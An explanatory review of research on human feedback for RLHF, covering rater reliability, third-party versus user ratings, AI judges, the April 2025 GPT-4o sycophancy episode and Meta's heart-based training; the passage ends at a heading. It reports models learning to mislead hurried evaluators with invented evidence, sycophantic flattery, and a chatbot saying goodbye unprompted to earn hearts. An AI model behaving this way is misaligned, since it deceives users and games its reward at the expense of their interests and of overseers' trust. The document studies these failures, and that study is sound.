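Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from the PluriHarms data reversed 18.6% of verdicts on harm and shifted the average rating by more than 13 points. The paper's appendix supports smaller effects. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The reported 18.6% probably comes from adding these together, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Likewise, the two halves' average ratings differ by 13.2 points, but dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

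The measure of inconsistency in this analysis is also questionable. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. The measure isn't based on people rating the same prompt twice. Li and colleagues had built the prompts to range from harmless to dangerous, so a careful rater should give a low score to a question about how schools record grades and a high one to a request for pupils' personal details. A rater who gives both 70 because both mention children would count as more consistent.

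This may explain why the "consistent" raters found the prompts more harmful. They may have had more stable values, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest, or they may have reacted to alarming topics without distinguishing between requests. Filtering by this measure could therefore remove some of the most discerning raters. It would not disproportionately remove any demographic group, since age, politics, education and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

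Asking raters the same question twice is a fairer test, but here too doubt can look like carelessness. If a rater picks an answer with probability p each time, the two choices will match with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 68% for a rater who picks the accurate answer 80% of the time. For one who reads carefully but is torn 60 to 40, it is 52%, barely above the 50% for someone who clicks at random. This makes a careful but unsure rater hard to distinguish from a random clicker on close pairs. Easy pairs are more useful for telling them apart, because the careful rater should choose consistently.

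In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. This doesn't prove they were careless, because people whose choices matched their real preferences 80% of the time would produce roughly the same figure. The estimate is only rough because participants could also call the answers about equal. Slight preferences were less stable, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where people had called one answer much better. That makes the test cleaner but leaves out close pairs, where the make-up of the rater pool matters most.

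Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude unstable answers that are non-attitudes, but treat those that are constructed preferences as weak evidence and improve the questions that produce them. They did not test whether this filtering would make a better reward model. Raters with no preference could say so if the screen offered that option. In surveys, adding an "I don't know" option changes the results dramatically.

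### Judging against the clock

Hurried raters could also be easy for a model to fool. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the second task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

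RLHF hardly improved the accuracy of the models' answers, but it raised people's approval of them by 6 to 14 percentage points. When the answer was wrong, the share of people who accepted it rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task, from 47% to 70% in another, and from 30% to 48% in programming. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

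A bonus for correct answers can't make evaluators accurate if they don't have time to read the text. In the reading task, the evaluators earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes. Even before RLHF, they were wrong about 42% of the time on questions with two options, where random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

But the models were not trained on these people's judgements. For the reading task, one reward model learned from evaluators who had no time limit, and the other from votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. In programming, the reward came from two simple automatic tests, chosen to imitate how students check code. So the experiment shows that hurried people can miss errors in a trained model's answers, but not that hurried raters produce a worse model than unhurried ones would.

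Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the training itself (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026). The reward models for the reading task did not receive the passage, and the model being trained received so little of it that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and could increase its reward only by making its answers sound more convincing.

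With the full passages and a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the cut passages and the same newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the missing text was not the only cause of that pattern. The re-run covered one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

This undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but not the finding that people with three minutes often accept a persuasive wrong answer. The mistake also amounted to an accidental test of extreme haste, since a reward model that never sees the passage is like a rater who never opens the document. The model it trained learned to argue well without learning to answer correctly. The repaired version suggests that a judge with access to the evidence can teach accuracy, though that judge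 was a reward model rather than a tired person.

### Tired raters and raters who ask a chatbot

Fatigue and distress might change what people prefer as well as how carefully they read. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes a way to audit models for this effect. It contains definitions, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data.

A dataset mixes choices people made in different states. Suppose raters choose the more soothing of two replies 50% of the time when fresh and 60% when exhausted. If they make 40% of their choices while exhausted, they choose the soothing reply 54% of the time overall. With β at 0.1, a model that began by writing both replies equally often would learn to give the soothing one 83% of the time. This can happen without raters influencing one another, as long as the same working conditions push many of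 them in the same direction.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that prolonged strain leads raters to reward quick, intense emotional validation. They acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, not those who compare chatbot answers. The simplest test would be to show raters the same pairs of answers early and late in a shift. Outsiders can rarely run a rough version of this test on existing data, because public datasets generally lack records of breaks, workload and what a rater had seen before.

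Chatbot use by raters is better documented, although mainly for written answers. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey. The paper also cites earlier estimates that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a finding that 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions.

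Researchers mostly spotted these answers by their style or by how quickly people finished. A choice between A and B has no writing style, so a rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict is much harder to catch. Such a rater may also do well on gold questions and agree closely with colleagues who use the same chatbot. Unlike the errors from random clicking, their errors are shared, because everyone who asks the same model brings in the same preferences. On factual questions the chatbot's verdict might be better than a hurried person's. But the company would be paying for human judgement and getting AI feedback, without knowing which model supplied it or what instructions that model followed.

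### Which remedies have been tested

No published study appears to link raters' pay or time limits to the behaviour of a deployed model. A developer could test for a link by randomly assigning raters different time limits or rates of pay, training otherwise identical models on their ratings and comparing the models. Without that experiment, the case for better working conditions rests on evidence about the ratings.

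There is only weak evidence that higher pay improves the data. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers asked people whether "they" referred to one person or several, and had to discard the work of 23 out of 41 crowdworkers. That raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 and were right 80.8% of the time, against 68.5% for crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the groups differed in more than pay. Still, careful workers who are paid more can cost a company less per usable answer, because it discards less of their work.

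Repeating items is a cheap way to check whether raters are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. They estimate that a 5% check adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who contradicts himself on obvious cases but not enough for finer distinctions. With 20 repeats, chance alone typically moves a rater's score by about 10 percentage points, while the scores of a random clicker and an 80% reliable rater differ by only 18 points.

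Paying raters for accuracy works only when the company knows the right answer and the rater has time to find it. Gold questions help with the first condition. Wen and colleagues' evaluators show how paying for accuracy can fail when raters lack time.

Developers can also try to correct for shared shortcuts during training. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add a number to direct preference optimization for each rater's liking for some feature, such as length. If only answer A is long, the chance that rater k prefers it becomes

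P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + θk)))

where θk is that rater's bias towards long answers. Training then attributes part of the choice to the bias instead of to the answer's quality. When a rater with a strong liking for length picks the long answer, the model learns less from that choice. When the same rater picks the short one, it learns more.

The researchers first tested this on simulated votes with built-in biases towards names that signalled gender or race. Ordinary direct preference optimization raised a model's use of the favoured kind of name from half the time to 96% of the time, and the correction removed 81% to 95% of that shift. They then trained on MultiPref, a dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 real annotators. This made answers longer, and the correction removed about half of the increase without lowering the answers' judged quality.

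The developer has to name the feature in advance, and correcting for one feature can leave the bias from another in place. The developer also can't detect a bias that all raters share from their votes. If every θk rises by 1 and the score of every long answer falls by 1, the formula predicts the same choices. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the data determine only how raters' biases differ. In the example with careful and hurried raters, the company could use the method to measure how much more the hurried half likes length, but not to learn how long an answer the users want.

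## Can an outsider judge a conversation as its user would?

Even a well-paid rater with plenty of time is judging someone else's conversation, which researchers call third-party rating. In first-party rating, the person who had the conversation judges it.

Suppose the tenant asking about the deposit has already sent the landlord a firm letter. They want to know whether a court claim is worth the trouble, they are anxious about next month's rent, and they can't take a day off work for a hearing. They mention none of this. Advice to send a firm letter is useless to them, but it looks sensible to a rater who doesn't know the tenant has already sent one. The rater also doesn't know the tenant's goal, their mood or whether they could act on the advice. The tenant may reveal some of this by replying "I've done that", but a disappointed user may just close the window.

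Missing information limits even a perfect rater. Suppose 70% of the people who send the tenant's message would prefer answer A. A rater who knows that figure and nothing else about this tenant does best by always picking A, and will still disagree with 30% of those users.

### Users and outsiders on the same conversations

According to Svikhnushina and Pu's *Online vs Offline* (2024), Lee and colleagues and others had argued by 2022 that first-party evaluation, in which users rate their own conversations, best shows how people experience a language model. Testing this requires users and outsiders to rate the same conversations. Chu, Ai and colleagues did so for conversations in which people looked for information, in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022). Svikhnushina and Pu studied social chatbots. In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes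 Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025), Numaya, Moriya and colleagues asked how much people liked a conversation and how closely the chatbot's speaking style resembled the user's.

| Study | Conversations | People rating | Scale | Match between users and outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 1,131 collected, with a person playing the system | 51 users; 9 outsiders in groups of three | 0 to 4 | Same grade in 62% of cases when outsiders were unanimous, 48% when two of three agreed |
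| Svikhnushina and Pu | 1,920 with four chatbots | Users playing assigned roles; 441 outsiders, three ratings per conversation | Three points for overall quality | Correlation of 0.32 |
| Numaya and colleagues | 314 with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1, of which outsiders rated 96 | 39 users; three outsiders per conversation | 1 to 5 | Correlations of 0.14 and 0.35 for liking, −0.28 and 0.01 for style |

The users in the search study brought their own questions. When two of three outsiders gave the same grade, the user's grade matched the third outsider's in 37% of cases and nobody's in 15%. Many of these disagreements were only about whether a conversation was satisfactory or highly satisfactory. When Chu and colleagues reduced the scale to satisfied or not, users agreed with the outsiders 91% of the time if the outsiders were unanimous. But when the outsiders split, the user still agreed with the minority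 in 36% of cases, so a majority vote would often have discarded the judgement that matched the user's.

The researchers also examined 33 conversations in which the user's and the outsider's grades were at least two apart. The user gave the lower grade in 29 of them. Eight of these users complained that replies were too short, and three that they were too long. Two said the system had been slow to respond, a delay that someone reading the transcript afterwards doesn't experience.

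The correlation of 0.32 in the social chatbot study means that outsiders' ratings account for about a tenth of the variation in users' ratings. The users were acting out emotional situations that the researchers had assigned, so they, like the outsiders, had no real need for the chatbot's help. People with a problem of their own might differ from outsiders even more.

The outsiders were better at comparing whole chatbots. When Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the ratings for each chatbot, the correlation between outsiders' and users' ratings rose to 0.97. But this figure overstates the agreement, because the correlation between the two groups' rankings was 0.61, which was not statistically significant, and outsiders could clearly distinguish only one chatbot from the others.

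Numaya and colleagues found that users' and outsiders' ratings of liking matched less closely when people talked about an emotional experience (0.14) than when they asked about a topic from Wikipedia (0.35). One user told the chatbot they had a big move in two weeks, and it replied that this was exciting and asked how they felt. The user rated the conversation 1 out of 5 for liking, while outsiders averaged 3.67. The user also gave it 4 for empathy and 5 for consistency, so an outsider would have struggled to guess what was wrong.

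Users' and outsiders' ratings of style had no clear relationship. In a conversation about taxes, the user began formally while the chatbot said things like "Ah" and "huh", and the user later became more casual. Outsiders rated the similarity of their styles 4.33, while the user rated it 2. The researchers suggest that the user noticed having to adapt, while the outsiders noticed that the styles had converged. That is plausible, but the user didn't explain the rating.

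### What the gap would do to a trained model

All three studies measured ratings, and none trained one chatbot on users' judgements and another on outsiders' judgements of the same conversations. Low agreement doesn't by itself show that the chatbot trained on outsiders' judgements would be worse. The chatbot gets the same message as the rater, and that message doesn't show which tenants have already sent a letter. If 70% of the people who type it prefer A, training on their own choices would push the chatbot towards A, and so would training on a rater who always picks A.

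The gap between outside raters and users does harm if the raters share a preference that most users don't. It also matters if the chatbot has information the rater lacks, such as the user's earlier conversations. A rater who can't see those conversations may prefer a generic answer to one that uses them well.

The 29 conversations in which the user was much less satisfied than outsiders judged suggest that outsiders may be too generous, since they overlooked dissatisfaction far more often than they imagined it. But these were the most extreme cases, and if outsiders were equally generous to all answers, it would not change which answer they preferred. Chu and colleagues also ran a test closer to preference training. They took pairs of conversations that the same user had graded differently and checked whether outsiders ranked them in the same order as the user. Outsiders did so for 71% to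 77% of pairs, depending on how the researchers combined their votes. That is well above chance, although comparing two separate conversations is probably easier than comparing two answers to one request.

### Which qualities outsiders can see

In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) collected 1,053 ratings of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Each rating covered 18 qualities on a five-point scale. They had no ratings from the people in the conversations, so they could measure only whether outsiders agreed with one another. But if outsiders can't agree on a quality, most of them can't be matching the user's judgment.

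The reliability measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of variation in the average rating that comes from real differences between conversations. With about five outsiders rating each conversation, reliability was 0.69 for both accuracy and satisfaction and 0.67 for usefulness, but only 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for humanness (how human the recommender seemed).

Many of the 18 ratings also reflected one general impression. Outsiders who thought the user was satisfied tended to think that the user trusted the recommender, would use it again and would buy what it suggested. Ratings of accuracy, ease of use and transparency were correlated as well. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect. A company that asks outsiders for a dozen separate scores may therefore learn little more than it would from one overall score.

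Users may be no better than outsiders at rating each quality separately. In the study by Numaya and colleagues, users' liking for a conversation correlated at 0.67 to 0.80 with their own ratings of its style and of how empathetic or engaging it was. Some of the halo effect probably comes from filling in questionnaires, whether the rater is a user or an outsider.

Outsiders may be more useful when asked about something they can see. For the Wikipedia conversations, their ratings of the chatbot's consistency had a correlation of 0.47 with how much users liked the conversation. When outsiders instead rated how much they would have liked the conversation as the user, the correlation was 0.35. With only 46 conversations, the difference could be due to chance, and neither rating predicted users' liking well for the emotional conversations.

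### More raters, more context and more imagination

Adding raters makes the average more stable. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Müller and colleagues put r at 0.30 for accuracy and 0.12 for humanness, so it would take about 16 outsiders to judge humanness as reliably as five judge accuracy. But the formula measures only how consistent outsiders are with each other. Sixteen raters who don't know about the tenant's letter will be more consistent than five in recommending that the tenant send one.

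Discussion among outsiders has the same limit. Chu and colleagues had outsiders reconsider their grades, look at one another's, and then talk through the remaining differences. Agreement among outsiders on whole conversations rose from slightly below chance (−0.13) to almost perfect (0.96). But exact agreement with users stayed between 31% and 38%, and outsiders became slightly worse at ranking pairs of conversations as the user did. (These percentages are consistent with a set of 159 conversations but too low to come from the same set as the 48% and 62% in the table.) A company that judged its raters by inter-rater agreement would have concluded that the discussions had greatly improved their grading.

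Asking outsiders to imagine being the user doesn't eliminate the gap either. Outsiders in both the search and style studies were asked to do this, much as OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters which output they would rather receive. Neither study included a comparison group without the instruction, so it may still help a little.

More context helps an outsider judge a conversation only if it is the right context. A psychological profile, for example, doesn't show whether a user wants advice or just wants to complain. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 conversations between 11 Americans and chatbots on topics such as money and friends. After each exchange, the participants compared the chatbot's reply with a revised version and with one they had written themselves. Eleven AI models then predicted these choices and got between 45% and 65% right, where guessing would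 give 50%. Giving the models each person's psychological profile and mood before the conversation did not improve most models' overall scores.

Three human outsiders tried the same task on seven of the conversations and scored 50%, 63% and 72%. Sharing a user's gender, age or education did not reliably help them. They were very poor at identifying what the user had wanted from the conversation, such as advice or a chance to vent. But they may have lost points by ticking too few options.

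One of the three had been the user in one of these conversations some weeks earlier. He predicted 60% of his own choices, slightly less than for other people, and changed his answer about how well the conversation had suited him. One conversation proves little, but users can evidently return to their own conversations and judge them no better than an outsider would. Part of the gap in all these studies must come from users who would have given different ratings if asked again.

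### AI judges as outsiders

A model that rates a conversation is also an outsider, but it can match users' ratings more closely than human outsiders do. In the social chatbot study, GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with users' ratings, compared with 0.32 for the human outsiders. GPT-4 had detailed instructions, while the human outsiders agreed with one another barely more than they would have by chance.

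Other studies found that AI judges agreed more with human outsiders than with users. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people guessed which of two systems a user would find more satisfying, with "about the same" as a third option. Two people agreed 47% of the time, while a person and an AI judge agreed 59% of the time. This suggests that an AI judge can stand in for a human outsider, but it doesn't show that either is right about the user.

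Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, interviewed 21 researchers while they used a tool that writes literature reports tailored to their own papers. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. AI judges never predicted these verdicts better than a rule that always gives the most common one. The interviews revealed nine kinds of error that the judges missed. One was a profile that overstated the researcher's expertise, which anyone else would find hard to notice.

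AI judges can also fail to recognize when an answer fixes a user's complaint. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took complaints from real conversations and had a model revise its answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. They looked at cases where only the revision made with the complaint solved the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did not see the complaint, preferred that revision in 34% of cases when a larger model had written both revisions, and in 54% when a smaller one had.

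These two figures are shaky because they depend on another AI judgement about which revisions had solved the problem, and human checkers agreed with that judgement only weakly (0.24, where 0 is chance). The researchers also planted errors in good answers, which made the right verdict much clearer, and agreement with human checkers rose to 0.81. In this test, Gemini preferred the corrected answer in 55% and 81% of cases, so it often failed to prefer a correction even when the fault was an outright mistake.

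In the largest comparison, *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) gathered 1.17 million answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They had four AI models rank some of the answers to each question, and these rankings had a correlation of between −0.13 and 0.18 with the rankings by votes. When the researchers asked models to write answers that would get more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. The answers people had voted for stood out more for their emotion and memorable wording.

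Those votes came from readers, not from the person who asked, and they depend partly on how many people saw an answer. Zhang and colleagues also had 100 people choose between AI-written answers and real ones, and the participants chose the AI-written answer 60% of the time. So the AI models may be poor at predicting which answers become popular, but not at predicting which answer someone would choose.

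### When the outsider knows better

So far the user's verdict has been the standard, but users can be mistaken or flattered. The tenant may love an answer that calls the landlord a crook but gets the law wrong. A housing lawyer who has never met the tenant would notice the error.

A pleasant conversation can mislead outsiders too, so they need the relevant facts. *GAUGE* (2026) examined AI agents that carry out tasks such as handling airline bookings. Three people rated how satisfying 150 conversations seemed. The agent had failed at its task in 57.5% of the conversations they rated satisfying, which is about the failure rate for the whole set. Two AI judges gave very similar ratings and so had the same weakness. A judge that also knew the company's policy was better at spotting failures. The customers were simulated, so the study doesn't show how often real ones are fooled. But a real passenger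 who is wrongly told that their flight has been changed may well leave happy.

Users find it harder to discount flattery when they are upset. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) scores emotional-support replies on whether they endorse the writer's moral view of a situation and amplify the writer's feelings. Somebody furious with a friend might enjoy such a reply, and an outsider has less reason to. Two AI models' scores for the same replies showed mostly the same patterns, so judges can apply the criteria fairly consistently, but this doesn't show that their verdicts are better for the writer than the writer's own.

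The argument for outsiders is strongest when an answer may hurt somebody else. If the chatbot helps the tenant write a letter that falsely accuses the landlord of theft, the tenant may be delighted, and the landlord has no say in the rating. An outsider gains nothing if the letter works. However, none of the studies that compared users with outsiders asked both groups about safety or harm to others, so no one has measured how much better outsiders are at noticing it. A company could follow Coyne's advice to separate the questions, asking users whether an answer met their need and having informed outsiders check its accuracy and its effect on other people. It would still have to decide which answer to train on when users and outsiders disagree.

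## Would it help to let users do the rating?

The tenant who asks about a deposit knows what the landlord has already said, and loses the money if the advice is wrong. If tenants rated the answers themselves, without a company's guidelines or a time limit, most of the distance between rater and user would disappear. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for using users' feedback in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, which describes how Meta trained a chatbot on its users' reactions. They say that paid raters' judgments only approximate what users want, and that the approximation fails when a chatbot serves huge numbers of people with different goals.

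But a tenant usually rates the response before sending the letter, so the rating still comes too early to reflect what happened, and the landlord can't rate the response at all.

### Who gives feedback, and how

ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. ChatGPT also sometimes shows them two answers to their request and asks which they prefer. Visitors to LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) vote between answers from two models. Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on an answer and add a heart. Developers can also track behavior, such as whether people continue the conversation or come back the next day.

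When a user votes between two answers, the vote has the same form as a paid rater's choice, but a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart rates only one answer, so the developer never learns what the user would have thought of another. The missing comparison is a fairly small problem. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of paired answers, randomly discarded one answer from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest. That model was only 3% less accurate at picking preferred answers than one trained on the full pairs.

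The bigger problem is that hardly any users give feedback. About 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart, and these hearts cluster in certain kinds of conversation, such as those where people bond with the chatbot, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing.

Suppose 900,000 of a million users prefer plain answers, 100,000 prefer gushing ones, and everybody gets the kind they like. If 0.1% of the first group and 2% of the second press the heart button, the first group gives 900 hearts and the second gives 2,000. Gushing answers then receive 69% of the hearts, although 90% of users prefer plain ones. A company can hire more paid raters from a group missing from its pool, but it can't make satisfied users press a button.

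### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

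OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, involving memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

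An extra reward can have this effect even if the developer leaves the main one unchanged. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one. With the penalty strength β at 0.1, a model that began by writing both equally often would learn to give the flattering answer about 5% of the time. Then suppose the developer adds a reward based on users' thumbs ratings, with a weight of 0.4, that scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. The flattering answer would then lead by 0.1 points overall, and the model would learn to give it about 73% of the time.

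Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations. The results looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. The company sided with the users and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

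The trial with users was a weak check on flattery. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they will probably do the same during the trial, and the flattery will look like an improvement. The testers who felt uneasy were employees whose job was to judge the model, and they had no personal problem in which they wanted it to take their side.

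Afterwards OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a release over behaviour problems even when the numbers look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers, more personality options for users, and feedback collection that gives heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and described a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something has gone wrong.

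We can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each of the changes may have contributed. To separate their effects, it would have had to train versions of the model that differed by one change at a time.

### Three versions of Meta's chatbot

Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether users would give an answer a heart, using a million examples, a tenth of which had hearts. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, which came from paid annotators' comparisons, and differed only in the weight given to hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

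| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million answers | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | About 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | About 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Users gave more hearts to the versions trained for them, by 9.7% and 28%. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from just above zero to almost 19%. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person may send dozens. The larger increase is well above what chance would be likely to produce.

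Only the difference between two Bradley-Terry scores is meaningful, so the 4% and 16% drops in helpfulness that the paper reports mean little. The largest drop is 0.25 points, which corresponds to paid annotators preferring the version with no weight on hearts about 56% of the time. Because the score comes from paid annotators, some of this modest loss may reflect a difference between their taste and the users'.

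The goodbyes are harder to defend. People often give a heart as they leave, and in Meta's data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the most weight on hearts learned to end conversations when nobody had asked it to. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it repeatedly wished them a fantastic rest of the day and said goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many answers with a question. Many of those questions were probably just offers of further help, but some questions are necessary, such as asking a tenant which country they live in.

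Otherwise, the main change was in tone, with answers becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave correct refusals low scores.

Hearts are still more than random noise. Han and colleagues used the reward model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and its scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in the rate of hearts. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more closely linked to people staying. People who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of their answers on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot may both give more hearts and stay longer. People can also stay without benefiting, as Ouyang and colleagues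 had pointed out about companies that want to keep people on their platforms.

### How a small tilt grows

Neither company's users had to be very fond of flattery for this to happen. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Take a request that reveals such a belief, and divide the possible answers into those that endorse it and those that don't. If the starting model endorses it with probability p, then at the optimum that probability changes by

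p × (1 − p) × (E − C) / M

where E is the average of exp(r/β) over the endorsing answers, C is the same average over the other answers and M is the average over all of them. (The paper defines β the other way up, so that a larger value means stronger training.)

Suppose 52% of users prefer an answer that endorses their mistake to one that corrects it. The reward gap is only 0.08. If the starting model endorses the mistake half the time, training raises that rate to 69% at β = 0.1, and to 98% at InstructGPT's β of 0.02.

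Because of the factor p × (1 − p), the tilt shifts a model's answers less when the model is already confident. If it initially endorses the mistake in only one of a thousand answers, the same tilt raises that to about two in a thousand at β = 0.1. So the danger is greatest where the model is unsure, which probably includes many personal questions that have no agreed answer.

A reward that favours correction on average can still produce sycophancy. Suppose every corrective answer scores 0.5. Nine in ten endorsing answers score 0, but the tenth is so charming that it scores 2, which gives an average of 0.2. Very light training, at β = 2, lowers endorsement slightly, from 50% to 48%. Stronger training, at β = 0.1, makes the model endorse the mistake almost every time, because it concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, which are the charming ones.

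Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured answers that agreed with the user, and that this shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. They trace the problem to the people who supply the preferences, because training amplifies a bias in the reward but doesn't create it. The argument applies to both paid raters and users, so letting users do the rating helps only if they are less inclined than paid raters to reward agreement.

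### Are users more easily pleased than paid raters?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) compared three public datasets of votes on AI answers, using an AI grader to score how far each answer went along with the user's claims. The votes came from visitors to Chatbot Arena, paid crowdworkers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and participants in Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values.

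Chatbot Arena's visitors chose the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points for the crowdworkers and 1.5 for Community Alignment. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, Chatbot Arena's visitors and the crowdworkers both chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, so on this measure users favored agreeable answers no more than paid raters did.

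Much of this preference is harmless, because people often say things that are true and a good answer then agrees with them. But when the user had made an invalid claim about a moral question or a personal relationship, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and only 3.4 among the crowdworkers. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

Having more at stake didn't seem to make Chatbot Arena's visitors more careful. From the least to the most consequential claims, their gap in favour of agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points, while the crowdworkers' fell from 12.5 to 2.9. One would hope for the reverse if a stake made people want the truth. But the evidence is weak, because the grader judged how serious the claim was, not what the voter stood to lose, and some visitors type requests only to test the models. The datasets also contain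 different requests and answers, so differences between the voters may not explain the contrast.

The same caution applies to the broader comparison in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026), which aimed to discover what people reward without guessing in advance. For each of seven datasets, Movva, Milli and colleagues converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's within each pair. They trained a small network to describe each difference using about four features from a set of 32. A language model put the features into words, and a regression showed which ones were associated with an answer being preferred, after controlling for length.

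Refusal had the largest effect of any feature on LMArena, where an answer that refused was 31 percentage points less likely to win. When the researchers read the examples with the highest values for this feature, they found that the refusing answer was usually right to refuse and that the other answer often contained unsafe material. LMArena's voters also marked down answers that avoided sexual descriptions. Among Anthropic's crowdworkers, by contrast, an answer that went along with a violent or illegal request was 14 points less likely to win.

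Reddit users, whose upvotes formed another of the datasets, liked slang and jokes. PRISM participants, who were discussing contentious subjects, strongly disliked an informal tone. Reddit users also preferred answers that took a critical stance, but Community Alignment's participants did not. So a model trained on users' ratings would learn different preferences depending on where the developer found the users.

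The votes seem to teach some things by accident. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although three quarters of participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The topic had mostly come up where it was irrelevant. A model trained on those votes might learn to avoid sustainability even when someone asks about it.

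### Why having a stake may not help

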